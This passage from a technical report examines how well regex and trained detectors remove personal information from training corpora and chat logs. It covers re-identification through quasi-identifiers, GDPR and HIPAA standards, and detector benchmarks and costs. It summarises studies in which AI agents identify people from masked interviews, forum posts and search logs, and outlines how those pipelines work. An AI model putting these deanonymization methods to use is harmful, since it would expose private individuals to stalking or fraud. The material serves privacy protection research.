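| Email address | 214 | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| IP address | 99 | Above 80% | Above 80% |
| Secret key | 34 | Almost 80% | Slightly above 50% |

The trade-off between precision and recall is clearest for keys. Keys have no fixed format, so the filter looks for strings that seem random. The developers found that turning on more detectors or turning off some checks caught more keys but also produced more false matches. The sample had only 34 keys, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

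The email and IP results are probably too favourable. The developers chose the 400 files by running email and IP patterns, together with a tool that finds keys, over the original 4,000. A file whose only email address reads "dana [at] example.org" would not have been selected, so the most important misses had little chance of being counted. After volunteers labelled the files, the team ran its own detection tools on them and corrected the mistakes this exposed, but an address that both the volunteers and the tools missed would have stayed unlabelled. Labelling a few hundred random files from the rejected 3,600 would have shown how much the selection affected the results.

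Researchers know exactly what personal information synthetic documents contain, because they put it there. On synthetic résumés, Yashwant and colleagues' regex design had a recall of 88.9%, missing only the referees' names, and it left all 600 ordinary business terms alone. Results on real text would rarely be this good, because people write phone numbers and addresses in more ways than a generator does.

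*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) offers a better test, using 1,773 hand-labelled documents from a collection of 400,000 scanned ones. It measured the share of documents with a social security number that each of four general-purpose detection tools flagged. Presidio flagged 97%, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. In C4, however, none of 200 Presidio matches was a real social security number. A detector that accepts most nine-digit strings will find nearly all the real numbers, but nearly all its matches will be wrong in a corpus that contains very few.

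In the same test, the researchers labelled eleven types of sensitive information, seven of which were not covered by any of the four tools. The tools that detected addresses and phone numbers couldn't distinguish a person's home from an employer's office. The precision audits above have the same limitation, because auditors count a company's switchboard number as a correct match.

### Dolma's match rate

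*Dolma* reports that in 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive the corpus draws on, 0.02% of documents had one to five matches and 0.001% had six or more. The filter therefore changed about one document in 4,800.

The 2023 patterns found about 2.4 email matches per 100 documents in C4, which also comes from Common Crawl. WIMBD's counts for the five web corpora in the table above range from 2.1 per 100 documents in C4 to 14.6 in OSCAR. Dolma's filter also looks for phone numbers and IP addresses.

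These numbers measure slightly different things, since one page can have several matches, but that accounts for only part of the gap. If every C4 document with an email address had six, about 0.4% of documents would contain an address, which is still some twenty times Dolma's rate.

Dolma's other cleaning steps don't explain it either. They remove repeated paragraphs and paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, which would delete many contact lines at the foot of a page. But Dolma took the punctuation rule from C4, whose pages still have plenty of addresses.

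The percentages might refer to all pages in the snapshots before cleaning. At roughly three billion pages per snapshot, that would be about 75 billion pages, of which 3.7 billion survived cleaning. The share among surviving documents would then be about 0.4%, which is still low.

The most likely explanation is that fractions were reported as percentages. If 0.02 and 0.001 are fractions, then 2% of documents had one to five matches and 0.1% had six or more, which is the right order of magnitude for web text. As published, the figures are inconsistent with C4's. The difference matters because *Dolma* cites the tiny share of affected documents to explain why masking didn't affect model performance.

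Anyone could check Dolma's published percentages by counting its placeholders, because the corpus is public and the placeholders are easy to search for. If the percentages are right, Dolma's web pages contain at most about 3.7 million placeholders. At C4's rate, they would contain nearly 90 million for email addresses alone.

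## How people stay identifiable after the patterns have run

Suppose a filter found every email address, phone number, card number and handle in Dana's message and made no false matches. It would still leave this:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, the only vet in Harlow Creek. Mail [EMAIL] or [EMAIL], ring [PHONE] or [PHONE], card [CARD], order 2147483647, [USER] on the forum.

The vet's name identifies her. If the filter also removed the name, "the only vet in Harlow Creek" would still identify her, because anyone can search for a vet in that town and find her practice, whose website probably lists a phone number.

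### Details with no fixed format

The closest regex for names matches two capitalised words in a row, `[A-Z][a-z]+ [A-Z][a-z]+`. On Dana's message it matches "Dana Whitlock" but also "Harlow Creek". It misses "dana whitlock", as many people would type it in a chat window, along with "Seán O'Brien" and every name written in Chinese or Arabic script. A list of known names would also mask the ordinary words "grant", "may" and "hope".

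Names are also far more common than the strings that patterns target. When Subramani and colleagues ran Presidio over C4, it flagged 1.44 billion names. About half of the sampled matches were correct, which implies some 750 million real names, or two per document, compared with roughly 28 million email addresses and phone numbers. Many of the names must belong to politicians, athletes and authors, whom a developer would usually want the model to know about.

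Street addresses are a little more regular. The pattern `\d+ [A-Z][a-z]+ (Street|Road|Lane)` finds 14 Mill Lane, but it also finds "1969 Abbey Road" in an article about the Beatles, and it can't match "the farm past the chapel". Life events have no set format. A forum post dated 14 March that says "forty today!" reveals a full date of birth, but no date pattern will match the sentence.

Writing habits can identify people too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) lists never capitalising sentences among the small facts that help match one account with another. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that identified a scientist from a redacted interview, partly because the scientist had described the same research philosophy in nearly the same words on a public profile.

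Even people who read the text disagree about which of these details to remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 85 participants with its own labels. The participants agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the items the benchmark treats as always sensitive, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context.

### How quasi-identifiers combine

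A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that identifies someone when combined with other details. The United States has more than 100,000 veterinarians, and Harlow Creek might have 2,000 residents, but only one person belongs to both groups.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, shows with a voter list how quickly combinations narrow the field. The list had 54,805 voters in five postcodes (ZIP codes). Two sexes, five postcodes and every birth date in a century give:

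```
2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 combinations
```

That is more than six combinations for each voter. If each voter were equally likely to have any of them, about 86% would have a combination that no one else shared.

Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* estimates that postcode, sex and date of birth probably single out 87% of people in the United States (216 million of 248 million). The share falls to 53% if town replaces postcode, and to 18% if county does.

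Later work lowered the first figure. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* describes it as a maximum because Sweeney's calculation assumed that people in each age group of a postcode were spread evenly. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* used the 2000 census and found 63%.

To find the name behind a unique combination of details, an attacker also needs a public record that lists the same details. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a test on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data without names. Of 1,130 volunteers, about 579 had given all three details. Sweeney's team compared these with voter rolls and other public records and named 241 people, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

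Few web pages state someone's postcode, sex and date of birth together. The details are more often scattered over years of posts.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries for researchers to use. About 650,000 people had typed them over three months. AOL replaced each account name with a number, which stayed the same across all of that person's queries.

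In 2006, AOL released a file of search logs with usernames replaced by numbers. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in a small town in Georgia and for several people with the same surname. Reporters from The New York Times traced the searches to a 62-year-old widow who lived in that town. AOL withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it, and it is still available.

Reporters had to do some legwork to find her, which software can now do. Ko and colleagues selected 40 AOL histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs, institutions or interests, after excluding people who had searched for their own names. An AI agent with web access identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence, typically by combining a professional interest with local institutions until only one person fitted. Ten out of 40 is a poor estimate of the rate for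 AOL users in general, because the researchers chose the most promising histories. Once a person is identified, any searches they made about illness, debt or divorce are linked to their name.

### What people tell chatbots

Chatbot users answer follow-up questions as well as typing an initial request, so a conversation can run longer than the few words of a search query. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per hashed IP address so that heavy users wouldn't dominate. The study used Microsoft's Azure detector to look for personal information and GPT-4 to label each conversation by task and sensitive topic. About 87% of the topic labels were right in samples checked by hand.

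The Azure detector found personal information in more than 70% of the WildChat queries, mostly names of people and organisations, even though WildChat's developers had already run Presidio over the data. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive subjects that these detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Personal information also appeared where a developer might not expect it, including in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People paste in whole documents for these tasks, and the documents often concern somebody else. One user supplied details of a student for a recommendation letter.

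The 70% figure overstates how many users exposed a real person, because it also counts organisations and characters in stories, and stories are a large part of WildChat. The detector also mislabelled code such as `object.id` as web addresses, and none of the strings it labelled as IBANs were bank account numbers. Most were access tokens for online services, which are also sensitive. The users may not be typical, since WildChat offered free access without an account, and some people probably used it for things they wouldn't ask ChatGPT under their own name.

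Even with those allowances, the result counts against pattern-based filters. Email addresses, physical addresses and IP addresses were the rarest types of personal information in the sample, partly because Presidio had removed many of them. Names and private disclosures, which patterns can't find, remained.

### Inferring details that nobody stated

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Researchers call this attribute inference, and it doesn't require the model to have memorised anything about the person.

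Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled up to eight attributes for each user, including age, income, location and occupation. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. The labels are careful guesses by the researchers, who could see each forum's name and search the web, so the figure measures agreement with a human investigator.

The researchers then masked the comments with an Azure tool that removed far more than a regex filter does: places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and amounts of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The effect depended on how hard the detail was for a person to work out, which the researchers rated from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard).

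| Difficulty | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking nearly halved accuracy where users had more or less stated the detail, and helped much less where a reader had to reason it out. The rise in its effect at level 4 fits this pattern, because those cases often depended on looking up a name, such as that of a local event, which the tool had removed. The last row is weak evidence because its percentages correspond to nine and eight correct answers out of 13, a difference of one answer.

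### Linking masked text to a person

An attacker who already knows a little about someone can use it to find that person's record in a masked dataset. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, simulated this in three steps:

1. They split each original record into single facts, chose three at random and reworded them, to imitate what an acquaintance might know.
2. A search model looked for the masked record that best matched the three facts.
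3. Another model compared that record with the original and scored how much of the original information it still contained.

With unmasked text, the search found the right record 92% of the time for medical notes and 97% for WildChat conversations. After Azure's tool had removed personal information, the rates were still 79% and 82%. A language model that repeatedly rewrote the text to prevent such matches lowered the rates to 54% and 65%.

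The paper's main result is that 74% of the information survives the Azure tool. Completely unmasked text scores 85% rather than 100% on the same scale, so the tool lowered the score by only 11 points. The experiment shows that masked records remain easy to tell apart, but its medical notes come from licensing exam questions about invented patients, so no real patient could have been identified.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether AI models with web search could identify people from interviews with all personal names removed. They generated the interviews from public facts about 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. On 143 of the interviews, the models identified the person 75.1% of the time on average. Masking with Presidio lowered that to 62.0%, but even after masking, at least one of the twelve model set-ups identified the person in 85.3% of the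 interviews.

Wen and Li drew the 143 interviews only from those that at least one model had already solved. Presidio also had little left to remove, and changed just 0.42% of the characters. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and the years it lasted. Wen and Li trained a small model on successful attacks to find such phrases. Deleting what it found removed 2.64% of the characters and lowered attack accuracy to 35.1%.

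Without web search, three models with published weights identified between 15% and 28% of all the interviewees from what they had learned in training. When names stay beside jobs and towns in a training corpus, a model learns facts it can later use to recognise someone in another text, even if the phone numbers are removed.

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and handles, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

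The researchers also tried the reverse, starting from a LinkedIn profile and looking for the matching account among about 89,000. A model summarised each account, a search narrowed the candidates to the 100 most similar, and stronger models picked one and rated their confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, designed for tables of film ratings, found 0.1%.

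Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their CV are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. People who write more are also easier to find. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two halves and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

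### How far masking lowers the risk

Identification rates are much lower on less favourable material. Wen and Li also tried to identify people in all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. Ko and colleagues picked 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, and identified one person. They could confirm that match only because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

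Masking also makes bulk misuse much more expensive. At $1 a document, running an agent over all of C4 would cost $365 million, whereas the WIMBD scan showed that copying out its unmasked phone numbers and email addresses costs a few dollars. A spammer or fraudster who wants millions of usable numbers therefore loses nearly everything when a developer masks them. Masking does little against somebody looking for one particular person, such as a stalker, who can easily afford a few dollars.

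*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) accepts that removing specified items reduces risk "to some (unknown) extent", but objects to calling the result private, because whether a text is private depends on who wrote it, whom it concerns and who reads it, and no specification of what to remove could cover that. The disagreement among the RedactionBench participants supports this argument.

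Masking protects people against the bulk misuse of their contact and payment details, which is a common harm. But a company gives users false assurance if it calls their conversations "anonymised" after removing only a few kinds of string, and this could encourage them to write things they would otherwise leave out.

### Anonymous and pseudonymous data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", so Dana's job and town count as much as her card number. Under recital 26, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. The same data can therefore stop being anonymous as identification gets easier. Forum posts whose writers would once have taken an investigator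 hours each to identify may fail the test now that an agent can do the work for a few dollars.

Pseudonymisation is a weaker standard than anonymisation. It means processing data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. A chatbot company attempts this when it replaces account names with numbers and keeps the table that links them. The company still holds personal data, so the GDPR still applies. A web corpus with masked phone numbers usually falls short of pseudonymisation because the text still contains names like Dana Whitlock.

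In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* clarified the legal position of companies that receive pseudonymised data. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the Board could link to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the Board hadn't told the commenters about Deloitte.

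The Court held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient could reasonably identify the people it describes. The Board could identify them, so it had to tell them about likely recipients when it collected their comments. The Court also held that a person's opinions are information about that person, which would cover much of what people write to a chatbot.

An AI company might use this ruling to argue that a contractor who labels coded conversations holds no personal data. That argument could work for a table of codes and ratings, but it is much weaker for free text, because a contractor who reads "the only vet in Harlow Creek" needs only a search engine to identify the vet.

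In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. In February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, urged legislators to reject the change because it would narrow the definition too far. Dana's message would probably still be personal data under the proposed wording, because any developer could find her.

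The Board's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, concerns the trained model, where personal data may no longer be readable as text. Regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer has to show that there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting the personal data in the training corpus or obtaining it through ordinary queries. Masking helps with this but doesn't make the model anonymous by itself. The Board also lists masking among the measures that can support a developer's claim to a "legitimate interest" in using the data without consent.

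### The US list of identifiers

The "safe harbor" method of the US HIPAA Privacy Rule is much closer to what patterns do. It lets a hospital or insurer treat health records as de-identified once it removes 18 types of identifier, including phone and fax numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, web addresses, IP addresses, and account and medical record numbers. This method is easy to check, unlike the European test. The Privacy Rule applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't generally cover what people tell a chatbot about their health.

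The list also includes names, nearly all dates more precise than a year, and places smaller than a state, which a regex filter would mostly leave in. The rule would reduce the first sentence of Dana's message to "I'm [NAME], the only vet in [TOWN]". It also breaks up Sweeney's combination. A record can keep the patient's sex and year of birth, and it can keep the first three digits of the postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. A typical three-digit area has several hundred thousand residents, so roughly two thousand of them would share each combination of sex and birth year.

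Under the safe harbor, removing the listed items is not enough if the hospital knows the remaining information could identify the patient. The US Department of Health and Human Services gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University". No pattern would match that phrase, but the hospital could not release the record if it noticed the phrase.

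## Trained detectors as an alternative to patterns

A regex for names can't tell Dana Whitlock from Harlow Creek, but the surrounding words, such as "I'm" before a person's name or "in" before a place, usually make the difference clear. A trained detector learns these cues from examples in which annotators or larger models have marked the personal information.

### From labelled tokens to spans

A typical detector gives each token a probability for every possible label. Many use a scheme called BIOES, in which the label also records the token's position in a match: beginning (B), inside (I), end (E), or a match of a single token (S). O means outside any match. If whole words were tokens, the correct labels for Dana's first words would be:

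| I'm | Dana | Whitlock | the | only | vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-person | E-person | O | O | O |

The program joins everything from a B to the next E into one span and replaces it. Choosing the likeliest label for each token separately can break this step. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | B | E | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Whitlock | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

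The most likely labels for the individual tokens are B and O, which mark the start of a name but not its end. A decoder avoids this error by comparing only valid label sequences. B then E scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, S then O scores 0.15, and O then O scores 0.05, so the decoder masks the full name. A developer can also give the decoder a bonus for starting and continuing matches, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. A bonus for O does the reverse.

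### Presidio, StarPII and GLiNER-PII

Presidio's name model comes from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. Presidio gives each match, whether from the model or from a pattern, a confidence score, and the user sets a minimum score. According to *Hardening x402*, a pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0, depending on checksum validation, while name scores range from 0 to 1. These scores are not probabilities, so a single minimum can be too strict for names and too lax for numbers.

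On résumés for warehouse jobs, the name model sometimes extended a name across a line break into the address below, and it labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. Yashwant and colleagues fixed this with a list of words that cancel a name match, which would presumably also leave a referee called Jack in the text. After these fixes, Presidio caught all 900 items of personal information, but the 100 résumés contained only five different referees' names.

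The trained detector that BigCode built for StarCoder in 2023 is called StarPII. For its training data, 1,399 crowd workers marked 22,950 items in 12,000 excerpts of code. BigCode then compared the detector with the patterns on 4,000 excerpts, as *StarCoder* reports:

| Type | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | StarPII: precision | StarPII: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
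| IP address | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Secret key | 4% | 49% | 62% | 81% |
| Name | – | – | 86% | 97% |
| Password | – | – | 71% | 96% |
| Username | – | – | 52% | 75% |

For email addresses, the trained detector is barely better than a good regex. The regex had an advantage, because BigCode improved it after studying its errors on this benchmark. The detector is much better on keys, and also on IP addresses, where context can distinguish them from version numbers. Usernames were still too hard to detect, and BigCode left them out of its filter.

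StarPII was trained on code, which limits it on other kinds of text. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) tested detectors on ordinary prose. StarPII found no personal information in 23% of the texts about people's names, compared with 7% for Presidio.

Users of NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII choose which types of information to detect by supplying a list of labels with the text, and the model scores stretches of text against each label. In *Nemotron PII*, Steier, Manoel and colleagues (2025) describe its training data, synthetic documents covering more than 55 types of information, and report 92% recall and an F1 score of 64%. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so these figures imply a precision of about 49%, meaning that roughly half of what the model flagged was wrong by the test's labels.

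### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free download. It began as an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token from the text before it. OpenAI then changed it to use the text on both sides of each token, and replaced the output layer with one that chooses among 33 labels (four positions for each of eight categories, plus O). It labels up to 128,000 tokens in one pass instead of writing out a redacted copy. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, but only about 50 million are active per token because each layer sends a token through only 4 of 128 small sub-networks.

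The eight categories are people (including usernames and handles), addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, URLs (including IP addresses), dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most cover only information about private individuals. If the model worked perfectly, Dana's message would become:

> I'm [PERSON], the only vet in Harlow Creek. Mail [EMAIL] or [EMAIL], ring [PHONE] or [PHONE], card [ACCOUNT], order 2147483647, [PERSON] on the forum.

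None of the categories covers an occupation, so Dana is still easy to find. The model might also mask the order number. In the example that OpenAI published with the release, it masks a project file's number as an account number and a product's launch date as a private date. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 score of 59% on 100 synthetic samples that OpenAI supplies with the model. Dates caused 44.5% of the false matches.

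On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages, OpenAI reports a precision of 94%, a recall of 98% and an F1 of 96%. Results were much worse on SPY, a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on part of SPY, meaning that it continued training on examples from that set:

| Share of SPY training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
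| None | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Much of the initial gap comes from a difference in definitions. SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so correctly detecting the name of somebody's doctor counts as an error. Fine-tuning taught the model that rule. The model's low precision before fine-tuning would matter less to a developer who wants to mask every person's details, but the model also missed unusual account numbers in SPY.

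### Missing clues, disguises and other languages

OpenAI also tested how much the model depends on clues such as the phrase "my home landline number". The table shows recall on short English examples with no clue, with one before the item, and with one after it.

| Type | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| Name | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Account number | 80% | 100% | 92% |
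| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Date | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Secret | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| Address | 21% | 41% | 37% |

Recall of 0.32 on phone numbers without a clue matters most when chatbot users reply with just the number. The clue is then in the assistant's question, which is another reason to search the conversation as one text. Clues help less when they are far from the number. When a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later, recall fell as the distance grew.

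The model had mixed results on disguised items. Its recall was 0.67 on items with digits spelled as words, such as "two six eight", 0.63 on items with unusual spacing, and 0.98 on email and web addresses written with "[at]" or "[dot]". Precision on the address test was only 0.56, from 85 examples.

On PII-Masking-300k, which covers only European languages, F1 ranged from 91% for Dutch to 93% for English. On a separate synthetic set, it ranged from 76% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese, with Arabic at 88% and Russian at 90%. In another test, where a clue came before each item of personal information, recall was 96% in English but between 72% (Turkish) and 82% (Korean) in the other languages. The gap between English and the other languages may be smaller, because OpenAI elsewhere reports English recall of 86% on what appear to be the same 1,181 examples.

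Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found a far worse result for names, with F1 scores of 3% in Ukrainian and 4% in Persian. But the test used encyclopedic and news-like sentences from a general benchmark for recognising names, and many of those names presumably belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter should leave alone. Italian, which uses the Latin alphabet, scored only 5%, and English 40%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would miss a private person's name in Ukrainian.

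OpenAI warns that the model is "not an anonymization tool" and doesn't certify compliance with any rules, and that high-stakes uses still need a policy review. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own "privacy-preserving workflows" but doesn't specify what they are.

### Independent comparisons

Uppala also compared F1 scores on synthetic English test sets, nearly all with 2,000 examples. The comparison used a general version of GLiNER, not NVIDIA's.

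| Test set | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general) | 86% | 43% | 58% | 54% |
| Nemotron-PII (general) | 56% | 44% | 54% | 48% |
| Kiji (customer support) | 60% | 43% | 35% | 42% |
| Gretel (financial) | 55% | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| SPY (medical) | 46% | 27% | 50% | 70% |
| SPY (legal) | 45% | 29% | 50% | 59% |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on every set, but its lead over the other models was large only on AI4Privacy and Kiji. Uppala found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, overtook Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on 500 labelled examples. On medical SPY, XLM-RoBERTa levelled off at an F1 of 48%, while OpenAI reached 96% by fine-tuning Privacy Filter on SPY. Uppala trained for 3 passes over the data, whereas OpenAI's best result with a tenth of SPY came after 39, so XLM-RoBERTa may have needed more training.

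RedactionBench, which Brynjólfsson and colleagues built, is more realistic. It has 200 documents of up to ten pages, most of them based on real ones. People labelled them by hand, separating items that a filter must always mask from those that depend on context. Its score is:

```
                      coverage of mandatory items
score = ------------------------------------------------------
        mandatory items + false matches + boundary errors
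```

If a document has ten mandatory items, a filter that completely covers eight of them and masks part of three harmless passages scores 8 / (10 + 3) = 0.62. Masking an item that depends on context doesn't lower the score if the mask doesn't extend past the item.

Privacy Filter scored 0.58, compared with 0.47 for the best GLiNER model and an average of 0.71 for the large frontier models. On a subset of 48 documents, Privacy Filter scored 0.64, the majority choices of human participants 0.77, and GPT-5.4 0.81. Small detectors are therefore well behind both people and large models on realistic documents. The benchmark didn't test a purely pattern-based filter.

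Patterns did better in *PIIBench* (2026), which combines ten public datasets. Presidio had the highest F1, at 14%, because its patterns found structured items that the trained models missed. Piiranha, a detector trained on one synthetic dataset, scored 5%, which suggests that it had overfit to that dataset. All the scores are low partly because the benchmark includes many types of personal information that these tools aren't designed to detect.

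The labels in a test set can change a detector's score more than the choice of detector does. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled an AI4Privacy dataset. The original labels had marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't say what the code is. The same output from their own small detector had a recall for social security numbers of 24% under the old labels and 92% under the new ones.

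Hsu and Berlin also set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most one in a thousand real WildChat conversations for each type of information. At that setting, Privacy Filter found 95% of the phone numbers in AI4Privacy and 87% of those in Nemotron-PII, while GLiNER-PII found 81% and 99%, respectively. GLiNER-PII has an advantage on Nemotron-PII because NVIDIA trained it on other documents from the same dataset.

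A false-positive rate of one in a thousand, though strict for a chatbot, is loose for a web corpus. C4 contains about 1,700 real card numbers, and a detector with that rate would produce 365,000 false card matches, so its precision would be about 0.5%, the same as the 2023 patterns. The rate may be lower on web pages than on chats, but running the Luhn check on the matches would still help.

### The cost of a trillion tokens

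*Dolma* called model-based detectors impractical at its scale, and Subramani, Ghate and Diab called them infeasibly slow. To test these claims, the table uses published speeds to estimate one pass over a trillion tokens of English text, at five characters per token.

| Filter | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 530 processor-hours | $22 |
| Patterns and spaCy's name finder | 36,000 processor-hours | $1,500 |
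| Presidio | 100,000 processor-hours | $4,200 |
| Hsu and Berlin's detector | 4,700 GPU-hours | $9,300 |
| StarPII | 4,900 GPU-hours | $9,800 |
| GLiNER-PII | 21,000 GPU-hours | $41,000 |
| Privacy Filter | 46,000 GPU-hours | $92,000 |

The first three rows scale up Yashwant and colleagues' timings and assume four cents per processor-hour, the cost of Elazar and colleagues' machine. StarPII's row scales up the 800 GPU-hours that BigCode needed for 815 gigabytes of code. The other rows use Hsu and Berlin's speeds on WildChat conversations and assume 1,000 tokens per conversation. The GPU estimates assume a price of $2 an hour.

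The estimates based on WildChat could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since halving the assumed length doubles the cost. They may also be too high, because Hsu and Berlin processed only eight conversations at a time, and larger batches usually use a GPU more efficiently. Privacy Filter was the slowest of their four detectors despite its small number of active parameters, processing 6 conversations a second against 60 for their own 141-million-parameter model.

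Training a model takes far more compute than filtering its data. BigCode's 800 GPU-hours of filtering were 0.25% of the 320,256 it used to train StarCoder's base model. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6 million GPU-hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or 400,000 per trillion. Privacy Filter would add roughly 11% to that, and Hsu and Berlin's detector about 1%, ignoring differences between the GPUs.

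"Infeasibly slow" is therefore wrong for a company that can afford to train a large model on the corpus, though it is closer to the truth for a small team that publishes one. One pass over FineWeb's 18.5 trillion tokens would cost about $1.7 million with Privacy Filter and about $400 with patterns. User conversations are a much smaller job, at about $90 per billion tokens with Privacy Filter, so compute cost is a poor reason for a chatbot company to rely on patterns alone.

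### Combining patterns with a model

The simplest hybrid uses patterns for some types of personal information and a model for others. For GitHub discussions, BigCode kept its patterns for email addresses, IP addresses and keys, and used StarPII only for names. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, with rules for emails, bank cards and Russian tax numbers and a model for less regular items such as names. In the paper's own benchmark, the rules had an F1 of 100% on email addresses and 95.5% on cards. Yashwant and colleagues' fastest hybrid, which uses spaCy only for names, matched Presidio's recall on their résumés.

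Another kind of hybrid uses a lightweight filter to select text for a more compute-intensive model. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to web text. A name detector selected 1.06 million texts that mention a person, and a classifier then checked them for sensitive information such as medical history, crime or disability. Regexes can't reliably find such passages, and the name detector reduces the amount of text the classifier has to process.

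Patterns could select the text even more cheaply. The 2023 patterns produced about 38 million matches in C4. If Privacy Filter read 200 tokens around each one, it would process 7.6 billion tokens instead of 172 billion, and the cost would fall from about $16,000 to $700. The model could then reject matched timestamps and part numbers that no validator can exclude.

Using the model only to reject matches can't raise recall, however. The patterns found at most 81% of C4's phone numbers. The hybrid would find at most 75% if the model kept 92% of those matches, its recall on numbers with a clue before them, and at most 26% if it kept 32%, its recall without a clue. A developer should therefore not let the model reject matches that are already reliable, such as an IBAN with a valid checksum or a phone number with a plus sign and country code.

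Patterns can be much broader if a trained model checks their matches than if a filter relies on them alone. They could select any run of seven or more digits, numbers spelled as words, and any "at" followed by "dot" within a few words. These patterns would send "dana at example dot org" to the model, along with many harmless sentences. Names are harder to select this way because almost every web page contains two capitalised words in a row. Finding them requires running a model on all the text, which costs about $1,500 per trillion tokens with spaCy's name finder.

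## What filtering does to memorisation and extraction

If a filter masks every copy of a phone number in the training data, the model can't memorise that number. Real filters miss some copies, so their effect on extraction depends on how readily models memorise the copies that remain.

### Completing real addresses and phone numbers

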